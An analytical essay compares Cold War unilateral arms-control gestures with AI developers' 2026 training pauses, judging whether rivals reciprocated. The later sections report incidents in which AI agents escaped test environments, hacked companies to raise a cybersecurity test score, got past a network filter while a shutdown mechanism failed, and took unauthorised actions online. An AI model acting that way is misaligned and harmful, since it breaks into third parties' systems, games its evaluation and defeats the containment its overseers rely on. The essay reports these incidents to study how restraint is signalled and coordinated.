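Gorbachev responded so quickly that Bush's speech almost certainly prompted his announcement, but the timing does not show that the speech gave him a new reason to disarm. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and thousands of its short-range weapons were in republics that might soon become independent. The military had already begun moving some of them back to Russia. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, find that Moscow's reasons for accepting closely matched Washington's. Both governments feared losing control of these weapons and had less use for them as the armies in central Europe withdrew.

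Some withdrawals would therefore have happened anyway, particularly from the non-Russian republics. Bush's initiative probably made them faster and wider, because it let Gorbachev present them as part of an exchange between equals, and because weapons at sea posed no similar danger of falling into a new state's hands. Bush's decision was not inevitable either. Fuhrmann and Early, in *Following START*, conclude that it cannot be fully explained without his personal willingness to take risks. They draw on prospect theory, according to which people accept bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

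Two AI developers could respond to each other this quickly if both were already worried about the same thing, such as the theft of their models. A fast response would be real and useful, but it would be weak evidence that the rival would also give up something it wanted to keep.

Bush could act quickly partly because he did not need a treaty, which the Senate would have had to approve. Without a treaty, however, the initiatives included no inspections. Satellites could show that bombers had left their alert areas, but not how many warheads a guarded building contained or whether anyone had taken them apart. In 1998 Bunn and Holloway reported that the two countries were dismantling 1,500 to 2,000 warheads a year, but had not fully agreed on how to count or verify them. Bunn and Holloway warned that this could make such informal measures less acceptable in future.

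Their warning proved right. In October 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely kept its promises. The Russian foreign ministry replied that these had been goodwill gestures, not obligations. In the 2010s, outside analysts estimated that Russia still had about 2,000 short-range warheads, but nobody could say how many it should have had because there was no agreed starting number. The US also held weapons back. At the insistence of Pentagon civilians, it stored a significant share of its warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles, and it did not decide to retire them until 2010.

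Russia probably removed most of the weapons it had promised to. The two sides could disagree about the rest for decades because they had agreed that arsenals should shrink but not on how to tell when the cuts were complete.

### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a direct-ascent missile, which flies straight up from the Earth to its target. The test left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. On 18 April 2022, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of such missiles, and invited other countries to make the same promise.

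An earlier exchange might have encouraged the US to try this. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space, and Gorbachev later continued the Soviet halt in testing. The Reagan administration responded with a US test in 1985. But Bunn and Holloway report that in 1986 Congress cut off money for tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained, and kept some form of this restriction until 1995. Like the nuclear test moratorium of the same years, the Soviet gesture had more success with Congress than with the president.

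The United States gave up little when it pledged in 2022 not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. It had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, and it could still test much of the same technology by firing missile defence interceptors at other targets. The pledge did not cover lasers, jamming, weapons already in orbit or missile tests that destroy nothing. The US also operated far more satellites than anyone else, so it had the most to lose from debris and would probably have avoided destructive tests even without the pledge.

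The pledge was unusually easy to check. A destructive test scatters debris that several countries and private companies can track, so others would find out if a government broke the pledge. For a pledge from an AI developer to be as easy to check, it would have to cover an activity that leaves such obvious traces.

Canada joined within weeks, and allies such as Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea and France followed. By the end of 2023 more than 35 countries had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly also called on states not to conduct these tests, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions.

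Almost none of these pledges came from a rival. Only the United States, Russia, China and India had destroyed a satellite in this way, so the other countries that pledged were promising not to do something they had never done. India abstained on the UN resolution, and Russia and China voted against it. They objected that the pledge left the US free to develop and deploy anti-satellite weapons, and continued to promote their own treaty to ban weapons in space. Promises from 35 small AI companies to match a pause would be similarly impressive in number, but would not show whether the few companies able to train a frontier model would pause too.

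The US pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests helped turn a widespread dislike of debris into a rule that most governments publicly support. Nobody had carried out another such test by the end of 2024, but it is hard to credit the pledge for that. China had last destroyed a satellite in 2007 and India in 2019, and long gaps between tests had been normal before. Russia, China and India had not joined the pledge by then. The pledge is a statement of policy, so a US president can withdraw it without asking Congress.

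Meanwhile, concern shifted to weapons that the pledge does not cover. In February 2024 the US government said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied this, and two months later it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

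## Why some gestures were answered and others were not

The American pledge on anti-satellite tests required little sacrifice and was easy to check, but no rival joined it. The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in October 1991 required just as little sacrifice, and within a year France and the United States had stopped testing too. The sender's behaviour alone cannot explain the difference. The table rates ten gestures on seven features that might explain it. "Exposure" means how much the sender stood to lose if a rival took advantage. The ratings are rough judgements, and a historian could reasonably move several of them by a step.

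| Gesture | Cost to sender | Exposure | Timing in sender's programme | Ease of checking | Ease of matching | Receiver's prior beliefs | Domestic pressure on receiver | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet test halt, March 1958** | Low | Low | Just after an intense series | High for large tests | Low, as a US series was about to start | Distrustful | Medium, over fallout | US tests, then makes its own offer |
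| **US test halt, October 1958** | Medium | Medium | Series unfinished | High for large tests | High after a burst of Soviet tests | Distrustful | Low | Soviet Union stops within days |
| **Soviet troop cut, January 1960** | Medium | Low | As missiles replaced soldiers | Medium | Low | Distrustful | Low | No response |
| **US pledge on atmospheric tests, June 1963** | Low | Low | A year after a series | High | High, as underground tests continued | Mixed | Low | Treaty in eight weeks |
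| **US renunciation of biological weapons, November 1969** | Low | Low | After a review found little use for them | Low | High on paper | Distrustful | Low | Treaty, which the Soviet Union breaks |
| **Soviet test halt, August 1985** | High by 1987 | Medium | After an apparent burst of tests | Medium | Low, as the US wanted new warheads | Distrustful | High | US keeps testing |
| **Soviet troop cut, December 1988** | High | Medium | During military reform | High | Medium | Mixed | Medium, mainly in Europe | Limited NATO offer after almost six months |
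| **US withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, September 1991** | Medium | Low | As the weapons lost their use | High for bombers, low for warheads | High | Fairly trusting | Low | Soviet Union matches it in eight days |
| **Soviet test halt, October 1991** | Low | Low | A year after the last test | High for large tests | High by 1992 | Fairly trusting | High | France and the US stop within a year |
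| **US pledge on anti-satellite tests, April 2022** | Low | Low | 14 years after its last such test | High | Medium | Distrustful | Low | No rival joins by the end of 2024 |

### Cost, checking and timing

The two gestures that required the largest sacrifices, the Soviet test halt of 1985 and the troop cut of 1988, achieved little. Kennedy's pledge in 1963 and the Soviet test halt of 1991 required much smaller sacrifices and achieved more. This counts against the simpler idea that a rival will respond if the sender sacrifices enough. It does not refute signalling theory, because a rival can believe a gesture without wanting to match it, and matching a large sacrifice often requires a large sacrifice from the rival.

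Bowen argues that a gesture's credibility depends less on the size of the sacrifice than on who bears it. He compared nine Soviet attempts at reassurance between 1955 and 1988 and found that US officials believed five. They tended to believe a gesture when the Soviet leader seemed to be risking his own position, for instance by defying his generals, and to doubt it when the burden would fall on the population or the state. The theory fails in one of the nine cases, a 1972 agreement on principles of conduct, which the Nixon administration dismissed even though, in Bowen's view, Soviet leaders had taken a political risk.

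Outsiders also struggle to judge how much political risk a leader is taking. In 1956 the American envoy Harold Stassen doubted that the Soviet military would accept a cut of a million men, and Khrushchev told him the government would handle its generals. Bowen takes this as a sign that Khrushchev was willing to risk opposition, but Stassen could just as easily have concluded that the generals posed no threat to Khrushchev. Even though US officials thought the 1960 troop cut was genuine, they remained as wary of Soviet intentions as before.

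Governments also responded to gestures they could not fully check, as in October 1958 and September 1991. Inspection seems to have mattered more after they had responded. Without it, the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, and the US and Russia argued for decades about short-range warheads.

Eisenhower and Reagan had reason to complain about halts that followed a burst of Soviet tests, but the 1991 halt was just as convenient for Moscow, and other governments still followed it. Suspicious timing may matter most when the other government already wants to refuse. The receiver's schedule probably matters at least as much. The US would not stop in the spring of 1958, with its own test series about to begin. That August, Eisenhower gave enough notice of a halt for everyone to test before it started. An AI developer could likewise announce a pause early enough for its rivals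 to finish their current training runs. More of them might then join, but they would give up less by joining and reveal less about their intentions.

### What the receiving government wanted

Of the seven features, ease of matching fits the outcomes best. In 1963 both sides could carry on testing underground, and in 1991 Moscow already wanted to bring its short-range weapons home. The US, by contrast, thought it needed its soldiers in 1960 and its tests in 1985. The anti-satellite pledge fits less well, since China had not destroyed a satellite since 2007 and could easily have promised not to do it again. The ratings may also be circular, because a step can seem easy just because a government took it. For 1985 there is independent evidence that matching was hard, since a secret directive had called testing indispensable three years earlier.

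Scholars disagree about whether governments that don't answer a gesture doubt its sincerity or simply don't want to respond. The events of May 1955 are a good test. That month, the Soviet Union moved close to Western terms for a disarmament treaty, signed the Austrian State Treaty and agreed to withdraw its troops from Austria. The Eisenhower administration had named a withdrawal from Austria as one way for Moscow to prove its good intentions. Yet according to Bowen, the administration then dismissed the withdrawal as a manoeuvre to weaken the US in Europe.

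The political scientist Deborah Larson, writing in 1987 about the Austrian treaty, treated mistrust as the main obstacle and GRIT as a way to overcome it. Evangelista questions this kind of explanation. If the US was playing Deadlock, as he argues, no amount of reassurance would have worked until the balance of political forces in Washington changed. Kydd agrees with Larson that reassurance is possible, but argues that Gorbachev won American trust only through major concessions such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe.

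American policy on testing between 1985 and 1992 supports Evangelista's account. The Soviet gesture required less sacrifice over those years, yet the American response improved, mainly because the US no longer needed new warheads. The 1988 troop cut fits Kydd's account better, since NATO made its first offer while the communist governments of Eastern Europe were still in power. Evidently the same country can be unwilling to respond to a gesture on one issue and unconvinced by a gesture on another.

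Outsiders have trouble telling at the time whether a government doubts the other side's sincerity or would refuse any agreement, because a government that would refuse any agreement has good reason to say it merely has doubts. Evangelista relied on declassified documents, including a 1955 memorandum by the US defence secretary that the government did not release in full until July 1989. AI developers will need to find out why a rival kept training much sooner than that.

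A willing receiver may also respond by less than the sender hoped. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke, 1987) simulates states that try to influence each other's weapons programmes through actions instead of talks. One strategy it includes is "cautious reciprocity". Suppose two states, A and B, have each been adding ten missiles a year, and A cuts its increase to four. A cautious B would add seven the next year, halfway between its own last increase and A's. If A continued to add four, B would go down to 5.5 and then 4.75. But if A went back to ten after a single year, B would do the same.

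Misperception weakens even this response. If A were adding four missiles but B thought it was adding seven, B would cut its own increase only to 8.5. Downs and Rocke built a bias into their simulation and found that a larger bias would make this kind of bargaining almost impossible. Downs, Rocke and Siverson's earlier article, *Arms Races and Cooperation*, also considers states that misrepresent their intentions or cannot control their own agencies. A rival that responds to a six-week pause with a three-week one may therefore be reciprocating cautiously, and the sender might learn more by continuing than by treating the shorter pause as a rejection.

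### Changes of leader and pressure at home

Gorbachev's rise to power is the best-known example of a change of government that improved relations. In *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff studied a record of US and Soviet actions from January 1948 to December 1989, looking for shifts in Soviet cooperation with the US that its earlier pattern could not explain. They compared three possible causes: Gorbachev taking office, his unilateral initiatives, and American pressure in the early 1980s. Gorbachev taking office mattered most, and American pressure mattered less. His initiatives had some effect, but conflict between the two countries offset it.

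These results explain why the Soviet Union became more cooperative, not why the US responded. Schneider and his colleagues admit that the first two causes are hard to separate, because Gorbachev had to take office before he could launch initiatives. A change of leader on the receiving side has had mixed effects. George H. W. Bush was slower than Reagan to trust Gorbachev, and Jacques Chirac ended France's test moratorium. Kennedy and Khrushchev reached agreement in 1963 without a change of leader on either side.

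Public pressure has helped, but not reliably. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* describes a campaign for a nuclear freeze that won over the Democratic Party, and huge demonstrations in Western Europe. Reagan kept testing nuclear weapons anyway. Congress restricted anti-satellite tests in 1986 but forced a halt to nuclear testing only in 1992, when the US also had less need to test.

### Measuring reciprocity

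Individual cases cannot show whether states usually respond in kind, so researchers use event data. Coders go through news reports, score each action by one state towards another from hostile to cooperative, and add up the scores for each week or month. Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) used three such data sets to study the United States, the Soviet Union and China over four decades.

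Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each country's behaviour towards another from the recent behaviour of all three. If American cooperation one month helps to predict Soviet cooperation the next, after allowing for the Soviet Union's own recent behaviour, that is evidence of reciprocity. The model also captures responses that build up over several months. As an illustration, suppose two countries' cooperation each month equals 0.4 times their own level from the month before plus 0.2 times the other's, with zero as the normal level. If A makes a one-month gesture worth ten points, B returns 2 points the next month, 1.6 the month after, and 6.25 in total. Someone who looked only at the first month of B's response would miss about two thirds of it.

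Goldstein and Freeman found that the United States, the Soviet Union and China all reciprocated, and that relations improved through "two steps forward, one step back". In a follow-up article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), they described each country's behaviour as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and routine. Bureaucratic routine slows responses because officials tend to carry on with what they were already doing. McGinnis and Williams's study of 1948 to 1978, as summarised by Schneider and colleagues, found that sudden one-sided policy changes barely disturbed the US-Soviet relationship.

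Goldstein and Freeman also simulated different strategies. A version of GRIT in which the sender steadily becomes more cooperative did best. With a simpler version, relations improved only as long as the sender continued its gestures. Models of this kind understate the risk of generosity, because the response grows in proportion to the gesture and no country learns to exploit the sender.

Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear tests was one of six initiatives the researchers examined in detail. They judged it favourably even though the US kept testing throughout, because event data measure the general tone of a relationship, which can improve while the rival refuses the one thing the sender asked for. Similarly, an AI developer that paused might get friendly statements and offers to share safety research from competitors that were still training at full speed.

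Later researchers had software code the news, which made it easier to study shorter periods and more countries:

- Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997), in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, used weekly data on the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995. They tested for reciprocity and also for its opposite, in which one side yields to hostility and exploits kindness, and found several patterns of response.
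- *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs of countries in sustained conflict among the 12 it examined.
- Frank, Obradovich and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale*, applied a different method to a much larger data set. They found reciprocity between many pairs of countries, whereas earlier work had detected it in only a few.

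Together these studies make a good case that reciprocity between states is common, but they are weaker evidence that a gesture causes the response that follows it. Two governments may both react to the same outside event, such as a war or an oil crisis, at different speeds. One may also cooperate early because it expects a concession, so the response appears to come first. Newspapers report only a small and unrepresentative share of what governments do. The studies also score a friendly speech and a halt to nuclear testing on the same scale, although only the halt limits the sender's weapons program.

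### How much the cases can support

Yoder and Haynes noted in 2020 that there was little empirical work on reassurance between states. Ten cases are far too few to separate seven explanations, because seven features with only two possible values each would give 128 combinations. The cases are also not independent. Gorbachev's 1991 test halt was part of his reply to Bush's nuclear withdrawals, and the collapse of the Soviet Union contributed to both and to much of what followed.

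Historians are also more likely to write about dramatic gestures than about small ones that everyone ignored. Bowen's appendix lists 29 Soviet signals between 1953 and 1989, but leaves out the test halts of 1958 and 1985. Outcomes are hard to judge too. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the moratorium of 1958 to 1961 as a partial success that then failed, so whether a comparison counts it as a success depends on the end date chosen. Bowen judges eight signals in both his chapters and his appendix, and reaches opposite verdicts on three of them. For example, he classes the Austrian treaty as a failure in the chapter and a success in the appendix.

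Hindsight makes some decisions look worse than they were. Bush seems slow in 1989 now that we know Gorbachev kept his promises, but he had reason to worry about Soviet hardliners, who did try to seize power two years later. By contrast, trusting the Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 would have been a mistake.

### From weapons to training runs

What a receiver would give up by answering a gesture should matter for companies as well as states. A developer that needs time to secure its systems may join a small pause, while one relying on its next model to attract customers may ignore a large one. Other parts of the record are harder to apply to AI developers. Bowen warns that his findings cover only democratic officials judging an autocratic rival, in peacetime, in a world with two great powers. We cannot infer from them how the Chinese government would judge a pause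 by an American company.

Voters and legislators often urged governments to match a halt, but investors may press AI companies not to, because they usually lose money when a company holds back. An executive who pauses despite investors' objections takes the kind of personal risk that Bowen thinks makes a gesture believable. A founder whom investors cannot remove risks much less, so the same pause would be weaker evidence.

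Most of the gestures in the table involved two main rivals. A frontier AI developer has several rivals, and any one of them could undermine a pause by continuing to train. Suppose a company will pause only if it is at least 67% sure that all four of its rivals will too. If their decisions are independent, it needs to be about 90% sure of each. In practice the decisions would influence one another, so the first company to join or refuse might lead others to do the same.

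A company can hide a training run in an ordinary commercial data centre more easily than a government can hide a large explosion at a test site. But companies also hire each other's staff and buy from the same suppliers, which gives them informal clues that Cold War governments rarely had. In 1972 Nixon's chief arms negotiator had so little to go on that he reported, as an encouraging sign, that the Soviet delegation was drinking less.

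AI developers also have less time to wait for a rival's response. In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin, whom Downs and Rocke quote, suggested that the US temporarily put half its nuclear forces out of action. It would send submarines to the Antarctic and pile 20 metres of earth on missile silos, then give the Soviet Union six weeks to follow. The US never tried this, and few governments in the table responded within six weeks. A chief executive can stop a training run in a day, but companies release new models every few months, so six weeks is a larger part of the AI race than it was of the nuclear one.

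Finally, governments could count explosions, divisions and warheads, even if they argued about the totals. Bowen found that US officials took most interest in agreements with clear numerical limits. AI developers have no agreed unit for measuring a pause. They could count training runs, but a company can split one run into several or merge several into one. They could count computing power, but better algorithms achieve more with the same amount. They could count days, but a day's pause hurts one company far more than another. Two developers could each make what they considered an equal sacrifice and both conclude that the other had cheated.

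## The training pauses of 2026 and how rivals responded

An open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no pause followed, according to the Longterm Wiki. The leading companies began to pause parts of their training only in the summer of 2026, after their models had broken into other people's computers.

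On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the internet. They had hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face (which hosts AI models), to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Later that month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way to slow development. The signatories accepted that competition was too intense for any one company to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some training within weeks.

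### OpenAI's two-week pause in August

Straight after the break-in, OpenAI switched off frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools connected to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold with no end date. OpenAI described these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

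OpenAI said it needed the pause to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It also had early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune, that policy already committed OpenAI to pause development at this level. The pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI keeps its promises than that it would hold back if a rival did. Even that evidence is limited, because OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the policy.

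OpenAI called alignment a challenge for the whole field, but its statement did not ask any competitor to stop. The two-week pause was already over, so nobody could have joined it. Rivals had received some warning, since in July Altman had mentioned a training pause, and on 7 August OpenAI had revealed that it was slowing work on Astra. But they did not learn the pause's length or exact scope until it had ended.

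Anthropic publicly took the opposite position on 14 August, a week after the news about Astra. It said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the promise in February and that its explanation discussed what would happen if one developer paused alone. OpenAI had now done so, at least in part.

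### Anthropic's unannounced pause

On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work too. On 30 July it had reported three incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems without permission. A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic responded by stopping outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time anyone outside the company heard about the pause, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

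These dates suggest that the pause was already under way on 14 August, when Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The statement is consistent with the pause if Anthropic meant that it did not need to stop training a whole model. But a competitor who heard the statement that week would have concluded that Anthropic was carrying on as normal, so the pause could not have reassured the competitor.

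News reports also differed on how much training Anthropic had paused. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had stopped training unreleased models, whereas Axios reported that it had stopped using only some of its training environments. An environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them, and a company can switch off the dangerous ones and continue training on the rest. If Axios was right, Anthropic gave up much less than Nolan's description implies.

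Each company was reacting to its own security failures, but these occurred within weeks of each other, so the dates alone could make it look as if one company had matched the other. In statistical studies of reciprocity between states, coincidental timing can also look like a response.

Employee pressure may have been another common cause of the pauses. Some people in the industry, including the commentator Roon, who is widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, credited the "Pacing the Frontier" letter for the pauses. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused. Several senior safety staff had already gone. Voters and legislators pressed governments to stop nuclear tests, and researchers who can easily find another job seem to have similar influence on AI companies. This influence makes a pause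 more likely, but it also means a company might pause to keep its staff even if it had no interest in mutual restraint.

### September's appeals and the 11-day stop

In September the heads of both companies began asking for a slowdown. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI was publicly appealing for one by 9 September. Altman then told his staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, although Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the companies might struggle to agree on one.

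Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He had previously thought it too early to slow down, but changed his mind because AI had begun helping to build its successors across the industry and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack (Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Altman supported the idea of slowing down on 13 September. He accepted that it would have drawbacks but thought maintaining confidence in US companies justified them (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

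A week later, on 20 September, another OpenAI model escaped. This internal research model, in a restricted training environment, found a gap in the filter meant to control which internet addresses it could look up. Its shutdown mechanism also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models for 11 days.

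OpenAI's incident report linked the stop to the escape. If the filter had worked, OpenAI would presumably have kept training that week, whatever Altman had said about pacing. The stop could easily be mistaken for OpenAI acting on Amodei's call, because Altman had endorsed the call so shortly before.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic says the pretraining delay it announced on 30 November was the only one of these pauses not prompted by an incident. Roon had asked for this kind of pause in the summer, hoping that next time companies would slow down before losing control of a model instead of after. ABC News reported that Anthropic will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

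The delay came with three other measures. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security work could catch up. Anthropic also introduced the 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research, a much shorter version of the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. Third, it moved staff from model development to safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved indefinitely and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were moving.

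Here are the four pauses together:

| Pause | What stopped | Length | What prompted it | When outsiders learned its scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning on models due for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, with no end date for the largest run | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | After the two weeks had ended |
| **Anthropic, August** | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some security tests | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models | After most training had resumed |
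| **OpenAI, September** | Training of its most powerful models | 11 days | A model's escape from a training environment | Within about a week of the escape |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, by its own account | After the delay had begun |

A rival cannot coordinate with a pause it only hears about at the end. Eisenhower avoided this problem in 1958 by giving ten weeks' notice of his nuclear test moratorium. Of the four pauses, only Anthropic's November delay left competitors several weeks to respond.

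### What rivals did next

By 5 December 2026 no rival had publicly answered any of the four pauses with a comparable act of restraint.

| Type of response | Who responded in this way | Why it is not reciprocation |
|---|---|---|
| **Endorsement** | Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, after Amodei's September essay | They did not stop anything by endorsing it |
| **Parallel policy proposal** | OpenAI, on 30 November | It proposes future limits while development continues |
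| **Pause with another cause** | OpenAI in September | A security failure forced it |
| **Matching pause** | Nobody | |
| **No announced pause** | Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the leading Chinese developers | |

Altman's endorsement is weak evidence that Amodei had persuaded him, since OpenAI had been asking for a slowdown for several days before the essay appeared. It does show that the heads of the two companies were publicly asking for the same thing, which might make an agreement easier to start. But the endorsement didn't bind OpenAI to anything, and a developer that intended to keep racing would also have reason to call for a slowdown, because it would benefit if its rivals complied.

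Musk's support should be judged the same way. xAI's models had been behind the leaders', and a general slowdown helps a laggard more than a leader if the laggard uses the time to catch up. To show he meant it, Musk would have needed to delay one of xAI's own training runs.

The delay is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, although the proposal looks more like an answer because it came out on the same day as Amodei's essay. Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI presumably wrote most of it before they saw the essay. In the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, they suggested shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. It did not commit OpenAI to stopping anything that day. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and a limit on future systems doesn't constrain a company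 until its models get close to the limit.

The proposal may still be useful, because a company that has publicly said where it would accept limits will find it harder to reject an agreement on those terms later. But Anthropic is not getting a delay from OpenAI in the meantime, just as Gorbachev got talks about measuring nuclear tests but no halt to American testing.

Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta did not announce a matching delay in the five days after Amodei's essay. This is weak evidence that all three are racers, because a board can hardly review a training schedule in five days, and a company with no run due to start before February would have nothing to delay. Their behaviour since August is slightly stronger evidence. Every major AI developer had reported security incidents that summer, according to Axios, but OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading companies to reveal that they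 had paused training because of them. Others might have paused without saying so, as Anthropic did at first.

Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the July letter as individuals. Their signatures are some evidence of opinion inside those companies, but a researcher who signs a letter usually has no power to stop a training run.

Chinese developers had even less reason to see the delay as an invitation. One reason Amodei gave for not stopping AI development altogether was that the world "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His plan also calls for coordination with China on safety while the US keeps its export controls on advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Anthropic wanted to slow down only as far as the US lead allowed. Quek's survey respondents believed a threat less when the sender's other behaviour contradicted it, and the same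 is probably true of an offer of restraint.

People can react this way without doubting Amodei's sincerity. He may want both a slower race and an American victory, but the second aim makes it risky for a company in Beijing to respond to the first. The problem is smaller between US companies, because Amodei's proposals would apply to both Anthropic and its American competitors.

### What the pauses cost

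OpenAI said its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", referring to its whole programme of security work, which included the two-week pause. The company did not quantify the delays, but it said that monitoring its models' activity takes about 20% as much computing power as running those models. If the number of computers is fixed, monitoring uses 20 of every 120 units of computing power, which leaves about 17% less for the original work.

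That sacrifice is real and, unlike a two-week pause, ongoing. But a developer that is racing might also accept it, because a company whose models keep hacking other businesses will eventually lose customers or face being shut down by the government.

The pause does not appear to have delayed Astra for long. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, five weeks after it first said it was slowing the model down. Siddiqui reports that by then customers were using Astra so much that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to save computing power. In October, Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI also released a model only days after its September stop.

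A pause can set a developer back even if a release soon follows. Without the pause, Astra might have come out in August. A company can also sell a finished model while it pauses training on the successor. The delay would then show up months later, and rivals would have trouble distinguishing it from delays with other causes. Still, a competitor that saw OpenAI pause and then share the lead would not have learned that OpenAI was willing to give up its position.

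How much Anthropic is giving up is also uncertain. By Lifland's estimate, the six-week delay may set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The halt to general releases could cost Anthropic more, in lost sales, if it continues for months. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the halt, and companies usually go a few months between major models, so the halt will start to cost it sales only when its next model would have been ready.

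The staff transfer may be the most costly measure. A paused training run can start again in a day, but a researcher who has joined a security team and begun new projects is harder to move back. Employees also talk to friends at other companies, so rivals are likely to find out whether the move really happened. However, most of the staff had not yet moved when Anthropic announced the transfer. In Quek's terms, most of the cost was still to come in instalments, so a rival should check in the spring where those people were working. Anthropic said in August that it had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April, which gives it some record of making such transfers.

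Anthropic may also have lost less ground to OpenAI than the length of its delay suggests. OpenAI's two announced stops totaled 25 days, not counting the large run it put on hold. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI that autumn by about as much as Anthropic was now slowing itself. If so, Anthropic could pause and still be in roughly the same position relative to OpenAI as if neither had stopped. The delay would then be easier for Anthropic to accept and weaker evidence of its intentions.

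### The rise in Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares rose despite the delay. On 30 November, less than two weeks after they began trading, they opened about 7% higher and closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45.

If the pause caused the rise, the signal would be weaker, because a racer that expected a similar reward would also have a reason to announce a pause. Investors might have thought that a more careful company was less likely to face a disaster or a ban. But investors might not reward every company equally. Anthropic has long presented itself as the safety-conscious developer, and the same announcement from xAI might have looked like an admission that something had gone wrong.

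The rise in the share price is poor evidence about the pause. Over the previous weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated or mistaken. Investors who believed the rumours could have bought shares because they thought the company had made a valuable discovery, and might even have taken the delay as confirmation that its models were far ahead. These explanations cannot be distinguished from a single day's price, and the shares of newly listed companies tend to be volatile.

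The rumours also suggest that Anthropic may have delayed because its model turned out to be alarmingly good at breaking codes. There is no good evidence that this happened, but it would be consistent with Amodei's statement that the delay did not follow any safety or security incident, since such a discovery would not be an incident in the usual sense. If it had happened, Anthropic would have been reacting to what its model could do, much as OpenAI reacted to Astra, and the delay would be weaker evidence that it was willing to hold back without an alarming discovery.

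### Whether the pauses were for show

Well before November, critics had accused both companies of posturing. Gizmodo said they were "paying lip service" to a coordinated slowdown while they kept training and releasing new models. Nolan wrote in September that they seemed to be competing to look the most safety-conscious without slowing down enough to lose customers. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so each had a commercial reason to look responsible.

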